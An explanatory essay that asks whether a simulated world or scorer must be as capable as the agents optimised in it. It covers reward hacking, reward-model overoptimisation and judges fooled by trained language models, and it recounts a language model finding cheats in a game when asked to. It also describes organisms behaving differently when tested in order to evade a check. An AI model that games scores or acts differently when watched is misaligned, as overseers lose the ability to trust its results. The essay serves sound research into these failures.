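# Must a simulated world be as capable as the agents that evolve in it?

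## How evolved behaviour can succeed in a simulation and mean nothing outside it

A simulator is a program that computes how a world responds to actions within it, such as how far a block slides when pushed. Researchers use simulators to breed or train behaviour that nobody has written by hand, partly because a simulated robot can fall over a million times without breaking. But the behaviour that does best in a simulator is sometimes useless outside it.

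*Evolved Virtual Creatures*, a four-minute video by the computer-graphics researcher Karl Sims (1994), shows block-shaped creatures that swim, walk, jump and compete for a cube. Sims designed none of them. A program generated a few hundred bodies at random, ran each one in a simulated world, measured how well it did the task, and kept the most successful. It replaced the rest with new creatures, made by copying, mixing and randomly changing the survivors' "genes", the coded instructions for growing a body and its controller. A typical run had 300 creatures, a fifth of which survived each round, and lasted 50 to 100 rounds. A procedure that repeats this cycle of scoring, selection and copying with variation is called an evolutionary algorithm, and the score that decides which creatures reproduce is called their fitness.

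Sims measured fitness for walking as a creature's average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or something snake-like, but the early runs produced tall, rigid towers that fell over. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of stories that Sims co-authored, explains why this worked. A tall body starts with potential energy, and falling turns that energy into speed. Some of the towers also somersaulted, which carried them further. To prevent this, Sims let each body settle under gravity before the timing started.

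In *The Power of Simulation*, the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles describes other creatures that moved by hitting their own bodies with paddle-like limbs, which worked because of a mistake in how the program conserved momentum. She also quotes the warning Sims drew from such cases, that any bug that leaks energy, even a rounding error, "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures".

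Evolution is one kind of optimiser, a process that searches for behaviour with a higher score. Another is reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to do more of whatever earned a higher reward. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, give the example of a household robot that gains points for moving a mug towards the sink and loses them for breaking it. An agent's environment is everything it acts on during training or testing, including the software that computes the score. An exploit is a way to score well through a fault in the environment or the score, without the intended skill. People usually call it reward hacking when reinforcement learning or a language model (the kind of program behind a chatbot) scores well through exploits.

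### Free energy from a fast twitch

According to Lehman and colleagues, the first version of Sims's simulator calculated how swimming creatures moved using the Euler method, the simplest technique available. It handled ordinary motion well, but creatures that twitched small body parts very fast gained energy from nowhere and swam at impossible speeds.

Take the plainest thing that moves back and forth, a weight on a spring with no friction. Let x be its position, v its velocity and w its frequency, in radians per second, so that its acceleration is −w²x. A computer cannot follow the motion continuously. It jumps ahead by a small time step, dt, and the explicit Euler method makes each jump as if velocity and acceleration stayed fixed for the whole step:

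new x = x + v·dt

new v = v − w²x·dt

The energy of the weight, per unit of mass, is E = ½(v² + w²x²). On a real frictionless spring it never changes. Put the new x and the new v into that formula, though, and the two terms that contain the product xv cancel, which leaves

new E = (1 + w²dt²)·E

The factor in brackets is always greater than 1, so every step adds energy, however small the step. A fast motion gains far more energy than a slow one.

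| Frequency w | Time step dt | Energy factor per step | After 1 second | After 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 s | 1.0001 | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 0.01 s | 1.01 | 2.7 | about 21,000 |
| 10 | 0.005 s | 1.0025 | 1.65 | about 150 |

The slow weight's energy grows by about 1% a second, too little for an observer to notice. The fast weight, at only one and a half swings a second, multiplies its energy by about 2.7 in a second and by thousands in a ten-second trial. Creatures can evolve to exploit this without understanding it, because a mutant that twitches a little faster travels further and leaves more offspring, so the next generation twitches faster. Small parts probably helped because Sims made strength grow with cross-section and mass with volume, so small parts were strong for their weight.

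The calculations illustrate the mechanism and do not reconstruct a particular creature. Sims's swimmers had muscles, and drag from the simulated water would have offset some of the gain.

Halving the time step doubles the computing and slows the energy gain, but an oscillator about 1.4 times as fast gains energy at the old rate, as the last row of the table shows. A better formula helps much more than a shorter step. Sims's published system used a fourth-order Runge-Kutta method, which samples the motion several times within each step, and it adjusted the step according to an estimate of its own error. At the same 0.01-second step, a method of that order changes the fast weight's energy by roughly a millionth in a second. Once Sims had patched the exploits, his creatures evolved many ways of moving that broke no physical laws.

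### Three different failures

A falling tower and a twitching swimmer both scored well because of mistakes, but the mistakes were different. The simulator got the tower's fall right, since a real tower would fall over too. The fault was in the score, because average speed over ten seconds is a poor measure of walking. If the trial ran for a minute, a tower that lay still after its fall would score a sixth as much.

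Scores of this sort are surprisingly hard to fix. When Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump, on a different simulator, he first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. This produced small creatures, about 15 cm tall, that cleared about 7 cm, but occasionally it produced a tall tower that just stood there. So he changed the score to the distance between the ground and the block that had started lowest. Some of the next creatures seemed to jump nearly ten times as high. They were long poles with a heavy head, and instead of jumping they kicked off, toppled head first and swung the foot up into the air.

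The score for the swimmers was reasonable, since Sims did want speed through water, but the environment permitted something it should not have. Lehman and colleagues describe a similar case in which William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' well-vetted model of the forces between atoms. The search placed every atom at the same point in space. The physicists patched the model, but the next result broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

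Dharna and colleagues make the same distinction between a flawed reward and an under-constrained environment, based on whether the fix is a new score or a change to the world. They admit that the distinction is fuzzy. In one of their cases, agents that were supposed to learn small battles in the video game StarCraft II left the area in which the training software controlled them. The game's built-in player then took over their units and fought competently. The researchers changed the area's boundary so that this could not happen. Dharna and colleagues say they would have classed the case as a flawed reward if the fix had been to dock points instead.

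Even where the score and the physics are both sound, an agent can fail in a third way, by behaving differently when someone tests it. Digital organisms have done this by halting their replication inside a test chamber. Language models can at least suspect that they are being tested. In 2024 staff at the AI company Anthropic placed a sentence about pizza toppings among unrelated documents and asked their model Claude 3 Opus a question that only this sentence could answer. The model found it, and added that someone might have put it there as a joke or a test. Dharna and colleagues are careful to say that noticing a test is not cheating on it, but a system that can tell a test from ordinary use could act differently in the two. A good test result would then be little evidence of how the system behaves in ordinary use.

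A behaviour can be called meaningful if it holds outside the simulation that produced it, as when a swimmer still swims in a more accurate program or in water. All of these failures threaten meaning in this sense. Whether the falling tower's behaviour is meaningful depends on what should carry over. The tower would also fall on real ground, but it never had the skill that the score was supposed to measure.

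Strange results can also be meaningful, so somebody has to check whether a surprising one is an exploit. In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that assembled virtual optics experiments and looked for unusual kinds of entanglement, a quantum link between particles of light. With the parts he had allowed, he expected at most nine dimensions of entanglement, the product of three from each of two photon pairs. The program found an arrangement that gave ten. Krenn found no bug. The arrangement left it undetermined which of two crystals had produced the photons, which added a dimension. It resembled a physical experiment from the early 1990s that Krenn had not known about. Laboratories have since confirmed some of the predictions that grew out of the finding.

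### What the anecdotes can support

Most of these cases come from two collections that Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune both worked on. For the first, Lehman and colleagues wrote to the mailing lists of researchers who study evolution in computers, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes as a "greatest hits". Dharna and colleagues published the sequel in August 2026, which covers machine learning in general. Of its 26 anecdotes, 16 were newly told by the scientists involved and the rest came from interviews, papers and posts. Dharna and colleagues mostly left out tests built to provoke bad behaviour, since they wanted surprises that turned up during other work.

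One true story is enough to show that something can happen. The collections also show that similar tricks turn up in unrelated projects, so a single careless programmer cannot explain them. An evolutionary search produced a gait in which a simulated six-legged robot flipped over and walked on its elbows. Years later, a simulated humanoid trained by reinforcement learning learned to slide along on its hips, with its feet almost never touching the ground. Neither team had thought it possible to move without using the feet.

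Those 90 submissions can't show how often exploits occur, because nobody knows how many experiments lie behind them. Researchers don't send in stories about simulated robots that walked as planned, and the editors then chose the best stories from what they had, which makes exploits seem more common. But researchers also tend to fix the bug, run the experiment again and publish only the final version, and exploits that nobody notices are never reported, which makes them seem rarer. Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise is common in their field. They may well be right, but 32 chosen anecdotes cannot establish it, and they suggest a survey of researchers as future work.

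The evidence is also weaker where it depends on people's memories. Hayles describes creatures that paddled along because of an error in how the simulation handled momentum. Lehman and colleagues describe jumpers that knocked two corners of their bodies together and flew into the air because of an error in how it handled collisions. These may have been two different bugs, or one bug that two people remembered differently. The account of the twitching swimmers is more reliable, because anyone can redo the algebra.

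### Three things that "as capable" could mean

Sims's warning suggests that a simulated world has to be as capable as whatever evolves in it. Whether that is right depends on what "capable" means. The word has at least three senses, and in practice a world can be capable in one sense but not in another.

A capable simulator might mean one that closely reproduces the physical detail of the real world. More detail would have prevented the twitching swimmers but not the falling towers, whose physics was already adequate. A simulator also doesn't need detail everywhere. Krenn's program modelled what each optical element in his laboratory does to light. It didn't need to model friction or falling bodies for its result to hold, because it was accurate about the things the search could vary.

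Capability might instead mean computing power. Using too little of it can create a flaw that evolution exploits. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that reduced computation by taking longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. The robots evolved bodies of only a handful of cells. The time steps were then so long that a creature's lowest cells sank into the ground before the program registered a collision. When the program pushed them back out, the creature gained free energy that let it vibrate across the floor. The team fixed this partly by adjusting the time steps, but also by raising the minimum body size and damping contact with the ground, neither of which needs a bigger computer. The Euler table similarly shows that more computing shrinks that leak, while a better formula nearly eliminates it.

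The remaining sense is skill at finding exploits, which is relative to the agent. NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987 that researchers have turned into a training environment, and one of its tasks is to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent with rewards based on a language model's judgement of what looks like progress, and it succeeded an unprecedented 40% of the time without ever leaving the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mould and hallucinated, which in NetHack makes monsters change their appearance at random. Eventually a monster beside it looked like the Oracle, and the scoring software counted that as success. Earlier training methods had missed this exploit, Dharna and colleagues report, and Klissarov's team suspected that their agent simply explored better. If so, the flaw was already there, and the environment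 became inadequate when a stronger agent was trained in it.

This kind of skill can come from outside the simulator. Hayles treats Sims himself as part of the system because he added constraints wherever the program lacked them, and she argues that a creator does not always have to be as smart as his creatures. Sims did not foresee the towers, but once they fell over he could see that they were not walking.

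## The argument that an environment must match its agents, and the arguments against it

Sims could repair his simulator because he recognised an exploit when he saw one. Researchers disagree about whether designers can go on doing this as their agents improve. The argument that they cannot, unless the environment improves as well, goes like this:

1. Designers enforce only the rules they thought of. An agent can do anything else that the code permits.
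2. An optimiser searches everything the code permits. It works from the score, and the designers' intentions are not in the score.
3. A stronger optimiser finds more of the behaviour that the code permits and the designers did not intend, and some of that behaviour scores better than the intended skill.
4. Therefore an environment, together with the people who maintain it, has to be at least as good at finding such behaviour as the agents inside it.

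The conclusion also depends on the assumption that designers can close a loophole only after finding it. This is often true, but some changes block many exploits without the designer having to work out any of them, just as bricking up a window stops every burglar who would have come through it. Much of the dispute is about how often an environment can be fixed this way.

Real optimisers also don't search everything. They move in small steps from where they start, so they mostly find exploits that improve the score a little at a time, as the twitch did for Sims's swimmers. A loophole that gives no benefit until an agent has carried out ten exact steps may stay hidden for a long time. Language models weaken that protection, because they can read the code and plan the ten steps.

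### Agents that can touch their own environment

The argument has a newer form for agents that are programs. Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, had language models write short Python programs to control ten characters in a game called Cleanup. The characters earn a point for each apple they pick, but apples grow only if some character gives up time and points to clean a river. Each program received the live game as an object so that it could look up where everything was. A filter rejected programs that tried to open files or reach the network, but it could not distinguish code that read a value from code that changed one.

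Gallego then asked the model Claude Opus 4.6 to find ways to cheat, and it found five. A character running an honest program among simple opponents earned 17 points. Teleporting onto apples raised its score to 34, freezing its rivals to 103, deleting the pollution to 765, and making apples appear at will to 999. Making apples appear also produced the highest group efficiency of any program in the study, so a supervisor who watched the group's welfare would have preferred it to honest play.

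Gallego concludes that "any verification pipeline must assume adversarial capability at least equal to the synthesizer's" (the synthesizer is the model that writes the programs). This is good advice about what attacker to expect, but it doesn't follow that the defence must be equally clever. All five attacks worked by changing values in the live game, and a program that received a copy would have changed only the copy. Gallego mentions similar standard remedies, such as read-only access and running the program in a separate process. He also saw no cheating in the ordinary runs, where nobody had asked for it, though those runs allowed only three rounds of improvement.

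### Ashby's law of requisite variety

A result from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, seems to prove the matching argument formally. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set it out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He used "variety" to mean the number of distinguishable states a thing can be in, or the logarithm of that number.

Suppose a regulator faces twelve possible disturbances and has three possible responses, and under any one response, different disturbances always lead to different outcomes. Each response can then produce the outcome the regulator wants for at most one disturbance, so three responses can handle at most three disturbances. Across all twelve, there must be at least four different outcomes. In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. A regulator that wants the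 same outcome every time therefore needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances.

The matching argument appears to follow if the agent's possible behaviours are treated as the disturbances and the environment's checks as the responses. But the derivation assumed that one response never handles two disturbances, and good security measures are designed to handle many. Giving Gallego's programs a copy of the game, for example, is a single response that gives every attempt to write to the game the same harmless outcome. Variety is also a poor measure of capability, since a program that prints random characters has enormous variety but no skill.

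*The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for supervising AI agents in companies, applies the law to human overseers. It requires that H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O), where H(A) is the variety of the agents' behaviour, H(O) is the variety of the oversight system, and H(A|O) is the uncertainty about the agents that remains once the state of the oversight system is known. Every oversight system satisfies this, however bad, because no system can remove more uncertainty than its own variety. A company therefore can't use the inequality to judge whether its overseers are good enough. The framework's practical advice, from the management theorist Stafford Beer, is more useful. A company can amplify the variety of its overseers or reduce the variety of its agents, and the second option doesn't require a clever overseer.

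Ashby and Roger Conant later proved that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. This doesn't support the matching argument either, because the model in their proof can leave out detail.

### How far an optimiser can push a learned scorer

Cybernetics can't settle the question, but experiments can at least measure how scores fail. Many of these experiments use a reward model, a neural network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Companies train chatbots with reward models because people are too slow and expensive to score millions of answers.

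In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. They then optimised a language model against these imitations, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest score is kept.

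In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the imitation's score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave at the start. Two formulas fitted the gold score R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast optimisation helps at first, and β sets how fast it starts to do damage. The gold score peaks where its slope is zero, and further optimisation lowers it. The peak is at d = α/2β for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. For example, with made-up values, raising α/β from 3 to 4 moves the best-of-n peak from 1.5 to 2 and the reinforcement-learning peak from about 7 to about 20.

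β fell roughly with the logarithm of the scorer's size. Under reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on size, so a bigger scorer mainly postponed the failure.

One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten answers, a scorer of 12 million parameters picked "A sponge". With a hundred, it picked an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris. It scored the tornado almost four times as high as the sponge, while the gold model rated the tornado below average. Results for single questions are noisier than the averages, though, and with 30,000 answers the scorer picked a pothole, which the gold model rated highly.

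So far this fits the matching argument, since a more capable scorer took longer to fail. But Gao and colleagues also varied the agent's size, comparing language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same small scorer. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both, and the gap between the imitation's score and the gold score was about the same. If failure depended on how far the agent's capability exceeded the scorer's, the scorer should have failed sooner with the larger agent. Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes, however, and warned that neither model was capable enough to manipulate a scorer deliberately, so their curves might not hold for models that are.

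*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) models how much data a scorer needs. In the model, the attainable gain in true reward is roughly proportional to √min(K, log M), where K is the KL divergence the optimiser may use and M is the number of comparisons used to train the scorer. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation brings no more true reward and risks exploiting the scorer. To make one more unit of K worth using, the designer needs about 2.7 times as many comparisons. The predicted dependence on data closely fitted the results of tests with scorers of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and a gold model of 70 billion. When M increases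 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, √log M grows by only 40%. This is about the best quantitative support for the matching argument, because the number of comparisons the designer needs grows exponentially with K.

### Whether stronger agents exploit more

A scorer can fail because it is weak or because the agent is stronger than it, and most experiments can't separate the two causes. Wang (2026) tried to do so in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* by training two small language models, of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school maths problems. The reward came from another language model, the judge, which was given each solution but not the correct answer.

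A judge can evidently be more capable than the agent and still be fooled. Nearly all the judges were at least as large as the model they judged, but training led every one of them to accept more wrong answers. A judge of 1.5 billion parameters accepted 45% of the smaller model's wrong answers before training and 99% late in training. For a judge of 7 billion parameters, the share rose from 16% to 47%. That judge accepted one solution that correctly found that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but then gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

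The better a judge was at telling right answers from wrong ones, the less badly it tended to be fooled (correlation −0.69). The gap between judge and agent predicted this less well (−0.30), and that result was compatible with no relationship. In one planned comparison, the judge with the bigger lead over its agent was fooled 3.5 times sooner than a judge with a smaller lead. But Wang had only twelve pairings and could not formally rule out the gap as the cause. Only one pairing had a judge smaller than the agent, which is the case the matching argument is about.

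*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for larger agents. Models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters trained against the same weak verifier, a program that decides whether an agent has completed a task. A separate panel of judges rejected a growing share of the points the verifier newly awarded, and this share grew at a comparable rate for all three sizes.

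Stronger agents can even exploit less. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for programming agents, compares agents' scores on tests they can see with their scores on hidden tests. Strong and weak models both did very well on the visible tests, but the weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones. Even the strongest models had some gap between the two scores. Stronger models probably exploit less because capability also helps with honest work, so an agent that can build the real thing gains less from faking it. The third premise leaves this out. More search finds more exploits, but whether an exploit wins depends on how well the agent could do without it.

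Other evidence supports the matching argument. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), which collects results on how safety problems change with scale, lists a finding that more capable agents often exploit badly specified rewards. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels (2025) modelled weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones in four games. With a gap of 400 Elo points, at which the stronger of two chess players would expect to take ten of every eleven points, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in a debate game but only 9.4% in a war game. The rates fell further for stronger systems. The gap may matter more here because the stronger side works against its overseer, whereas Gao's models drifted towards whatever scored well. However, the success rate also varied more than fivefold between games with the same gap.

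If stronger agents do defeat a fixed scorer, repeatedly updating it can backfire, because the tests used to guide the updates can mislead. In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) consider a task with two requirements and a checker for the first. Engineers test the checker by seeing whether it ranks complete successes above failures. Let q be the share of failures that already meet the first requirement. Even a perfect checker then scores only 1 − q/2 on this test, where 1 is flawless and 0.5 is guessing. As the agent masters the first requirement, q approaches 1 and the score falls toward 0.5, even though the checker is still perfect.

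On maths problems where the first requirement was the format of the answer, a perfect format checker fell from 0.92 to 0.52. Retraining the checker on the agent's latest work can make it worse, because that work no longer contains the mistakes the checker has to catch. Cieślak and Łubiński recommend keeping the old failures in the training data. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, suggests also rescoring the agent's behaviour with a panel of verifiers that the agent never trained against.

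### When a score cannot be hacked at all

Designers would not need to keep up with their agents if they could find a score that no amount of optimisation could exploit. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) worked out when such a score exists. They call a proxy, the score the agent receives, hackable if it ranks at least one pair of behaviours in the opposite order from the true reward. If there is no such pair, the proxy is unhackable, and raising it can never lower the true reward.

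Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. If the owner rewards only the attic, the robot will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning both other rooms, so this proxy reward is hackable. If the owner rewards the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is incomplete but unhackable, because no set of rooms earns more reward than another while being worth less to the owner.

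The proxy is no longer safe once the robot may act at random. Suppose the robot can clean the attic half the time and do nothing else, which scores 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. Or it can clean the attic 40% of the time and the kitchen every time, which scores 0.4 on the proxy and 1.4 on the true reward. The proxy now favours the worse plan. Skalse and colleagues prove that when an agent may choose its actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all behaviour exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two is constant. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent does each thing, so in every other case some small change in behaviour raises one reward and lowers the other.

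Considering only behaviour that already scores nearly as well as possible doesn't help, but if the agent is limited to a finite list of options, there is almost always a proxy that differs from the true reward and can't be hacked. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds one exception missing from the original theorem and proves a matching result for simulators. If an agent may act at random, then apart from trivial cases, any simulator whose ranking of behaviour differs from the real-world ranking will rank some behaviour above an alternative that is better in reality.

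These theorems support the matching argument's claim that there is nearly always something to exploit, but not its conclusion. They require the score to be right about every comparison, so even a scorer far more capable than the agent fails if it makes one mistake. A score can also be hackable without any agent hacking it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, because it counts differences too small to matter and behaviour that no optimiser would reach. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical test, which counts optimisation as reward hacking only when it makes the true reward lower than it was under some ordinary starting behaviour.

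A looser standard also allows a guarantee. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* asks when a simulator and reality can never rank two behaviours in opposite orders by more than a margin ε on both sides. Let each step be worth at most one point, and let δ be the largest error in the simulator's probabilities for what happens next. The guarantee holds as long as the agent plans no further ahead than

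H = ½[(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

steps. For a margin of one point and an error of 1%, this gives 11 steps. Planning 101 steps ahead with the same margin requires an error of 0.01%, so ten times the horizon needs about a hundred times the accuracy. Nothing in the formula refers to the agent's ability. Within that horizon, a brilliant agent is as safe as a stupid one.

### Checking can be easier than solving

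People can check a finished sudoku even if they could never have solved it. If an agent's task is also easier to check than to do, the environment can be much less capable than the agent. The clearest example is in mathematics, where proof checkers such as Lean verify proofs they could not have found. A mathematician or an AI writes a proof in Lean's formal language, and a small program called the kernel confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed list of rules. The kernel needs no mathematical insight, because it accepts only the steps those rules permit and doesn't have to be programmed to recognize every kind of invalid step.

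*How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that underpinned many results in the field. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, says the refutation came with a proof that Lean had checked. Lean's kernel could not have found that proof or any of the simpler ones that researchers posted within days.

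The hypothesis was about how much harder it is to solve a problem than to check a solution. In the problem called 3-SAT, the task is to set a number of true-or-false switches so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three switches. Checking a proposed setting takes one pass through the list. The hypothesis was that the time needed to find a setting grows exponentially with the number of switches. That is false, so finding a setting is easier than many theorists had assumed. Whether finding one must be much harder than checking it is the P versus NP problem, which remains open.

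Proof checkers have limits too. Lean checks that a proof proves the statement somebody typed, which may not be the statement they meant. For example, Fermat's last theorem is about positive whole numbers. If someone leaves out the word "positive", the statement is false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Lean would correctly accept that refutation, and an AI rewarded for settling the question would be rewarded. As with the falling tower, the world is sound but the score is wrong. A proof can also bring in extra assumptions, called axioms, so a careful user asks Lean to list the ones it relied on.

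Kernels have bugs as well. The developers of Coq, an older proof checker, keep a public list of errors that could have let someone prove a falsehood, and Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues reported in 2020 that about one had been found each year. An optimiser working against a kernel would be rewarded for finding another. But a kernel is small enough to study closely, and a second, independently written kernel can recheck the same proof.

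People still have to read the statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes the same division of labour for programming. Human reviewers can't judge every change a superior AI makes to a program, but they can judge the decisions and contracts that the changes must satisfy, because these are short, stable and few. The paper labels this as opinion. The hard part is writing contracts that capture everything the owners care about.

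For most tasks, nobody knows how to write such a statement. Even in maths and programming, the usual automatic checks are much weaker than a proof checker. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that these checks often test only the final answer, so a lucky guess with invented reasoning gets the same reward as a sound solution. A designer can use the advantage of checking over solving only by stating exactly what counts as success.

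### Complexity that comes from other agents

A different objection is that a world with simple physics might be enough to produce intelligence, as Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast. In evolution, he said, "almost all the actual complexity comes from other organisms", and a simulation generates that complexity itself, because the agents it produces can interact with one another. He doubted that the details of physics mattered much to human intelligence. Real materials break in ways that are very hard to compute, but some arbitrary, complicated rule for breaking would have served about as well until people began to build technology that depended on the real one, and by then evolution had already produced intelligence.

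Others think the complexity of the physical world was crucial and that simulating enough of it will be very hard. Part of the disagreement is about computing power. In a report on when transformative AI might arrive, Ajeya Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history performed about 10⁴¹ operations, or some 10²⁵ a second. Critics replied that the estimate leaves out the world those nervous systems were responding to.

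Suppose a simulation spent another 40% on that world. This would provide about 8 billion operations a second for each square metre of the Earth's surface. Each ten-metre square would get more than the game Minecraft needs, by one rough estimate. But if the same budget were divided among the 10²¹ tiny worms that dominate Cotra's count, each worm would get only 4,000 operations a second. Whether the budget is enough depends on which agents need realistic surroundings, and nobody has tested this.

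Even if Christiano is right that a crude world can produce capable agents, this answers only part of the matching argument, because those agents could still exploit the world's faults. An arbitrary rule for how things break could fail to conserve energy, as Sims's swimming code did, and competing agents would have every reason to find the error.

### What each side should expect

If the matching argument is right, exploits should become more common whenever search gets stronger and the environment stays the same, and each repair should last only until the agents improve again. A model weaker than the agents it tests should fail to harden a verifier against them. Crude simulators should produce behaviour that fails on a real robot, and environments that evolve along with their agents should do better than fixed ones.

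Critics of the argument that an environment must match its agents should expect the results to depend on what the agent can affect and how precisely the designers have defined success. In a game with complete rules, such as Go, players could become far stronger than any human without finding a fault in the game. A weaker model could make a verifier harder to exploit if it blocked a whole route of attack without having to guess each individual method. A crude simulator could be good enough if its designers stopped agents from relying on its inaccurate parts. If Christiano is right, competition in a simple world should produce complicated skills, though it would not by itself remove the world's faults.

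## Digital organisms that behaved differently when tested

The organisms that stopped replicating inside a test chamber lived in Avida, a program for studying evolution. Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, ran the experiment. An organism in Avida is a string of commands that copies itself when the computer runs it. Random copying errors occasionally occur, so some offspring differ from their parent. Organisms that copy themselves faster leave more descendants.

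Avida also feeds numbers to the organisms and speeds up any organism that does something useful with them. According to the magazine Discover (2005), the physicist Chris Adami gave organisms a bonus for reading one number, a larger bonus for reading two, and an even larger one for adding them. Within six months the organisms could add reliably, sometimes by methods that made no sense to Adami.

Ofria wanted to know how organisms evolve to cope with a high mutation rate. One way is to become robust, so that a typical mutation does little harm. But his organisms were also evolving to replicate faster by processing numbers. According to Lehman and colleagues, he tried to separate the two effects by preventing the organisms from getting faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, put the mutant in an isolated environment and measured how quickly it replicated there. The system deleted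 any mutant that replicated faster than its parent and kept the rest in the population.

Replication rates held steady for a while and then, to Ofria's confusion, began to rise. He discovered that he had been giving organisms in the test chamber the same numbers every time, and they had evolved to stop replicating when those numbers appeared. The test eliminated only mutants that replicated faster than their parents, so a mutant that didn't replicate during the test survived.

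This behaviour could evolve without any organism working it out. The system deletes a mutant that is faster everywhere. But a mutant that is faster on most numbers and stalls on the particular numbers used in the chamber passes, returns to the population and outbreeds its neighbours, and its descendants inherit both the speed and the stall. The organisms already gained their speed by responding to numbers, so they probably needed only a small change to respond differently to a few particular ones.

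Discover reports that the organisms stopped processing numbers, while Lehman and colleagues report that they stopped replicating. Either change would have let them pass the test. Ofria summarized the behavior as playing dead.

### A trait that appears half the time

Ofria then drew the chamber's numbers from the same random distribution as those in the ordinary environment, so an organism could no longer recognise the chamber. This helped, but replication rates kept rising, because the organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication.

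To see why that is an advantage, suppose that a task doubles an organism's speed, that half of all copies carry a new mutation and so go through the chamber, and that the chamber deletes any copy that performs the task during its trial. In the time that ordinary organisms make 200 copies, organisms that perform the task half the time make 300. Of these, 150 go through the chamber, which deletes the 75 that happen to perform the task there. That leaves 225 copies, 25 more than the ordinary organisms have.

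| How often the organism performs the task | Copies made | Copies tested | Copies deleted | Copies left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 200 | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| A quarter of the time | 250 | 125 | 31 | 219 |
| Half the time | 300 | 150 | 75 | 225 |
| Three quarters of the time | 350 | 175 | 131 | 219 |
| Always | 400 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

With these made-up numbers, the best frequency is half the time. An organism that always performs the task gains nothing, and the first such mutant would never have left the chamber. If every copy went through the chamber, a task that doubled speed would not be worth performing at any frequency, but one that tripled it would be. So more testing would have weakened the trick but might not have ended it.

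Ofria finally solved the problem by giving up the separate chamber. He tracked replication rates along each line of descent in the ordinary environment, and the system deleted in real time any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. An organism could now avoid deletion only by not replicating faster than its ancestors, which was what Ofria had wanted.

### What the chamber was up against

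By most measures, the Avida environment was far more capable than the organisms in it. It ran all of them, could record every mutation, and could delete any of them. Ofria told Discover that he had been promoting Avida as a system that gives researchers complete knowledge and control, yet he couldn't get the organisms to stop adapting.

A string of commands has practically no intelligence. The search carried out by the whole population beat Ofria's test, and another Avida experiment suggests how strong that search can be. The Avida team wanted organisms to evolve an operation called "equals", which compares two binary numbers digit by digit. The shortest program Ofria could write for it had 19 lines, and the odds of random mutation alone producing it were about one in a thousand trillion trillion. In 50 runs of 16,000 generations each, with rewards for simpler operations along the way, it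 evolved 23 times. Without those smaller rewards, it never evolved. The search was strong only where partial progress was rewarded, as it was in the test chamber, where a mutation that hid even a small gain in speed gave an organism an advantage.

This supports part of the argument that an environment must match its agents. It also shows that the comparison must be with the whole search, since comparing Ofria with a single organism would have suggested that he had nothing to worry about. His own rule was also directing the search. Before he built the chamber, an organism gained nothing by stalling on a particular set of numbers.

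Ofria's fix suggests that a simulated world need not be as capable as the agents that evolve in it. He measured how fast the organisms replicated in their normal environment, so he didn't have to predict their next trick or make the environment better at finding tricks. This was acceptable because a fast-replicating organism does no harm before the system deletes it. Where a single bad action could be disastrous, catching it in ordinary use may be too late.

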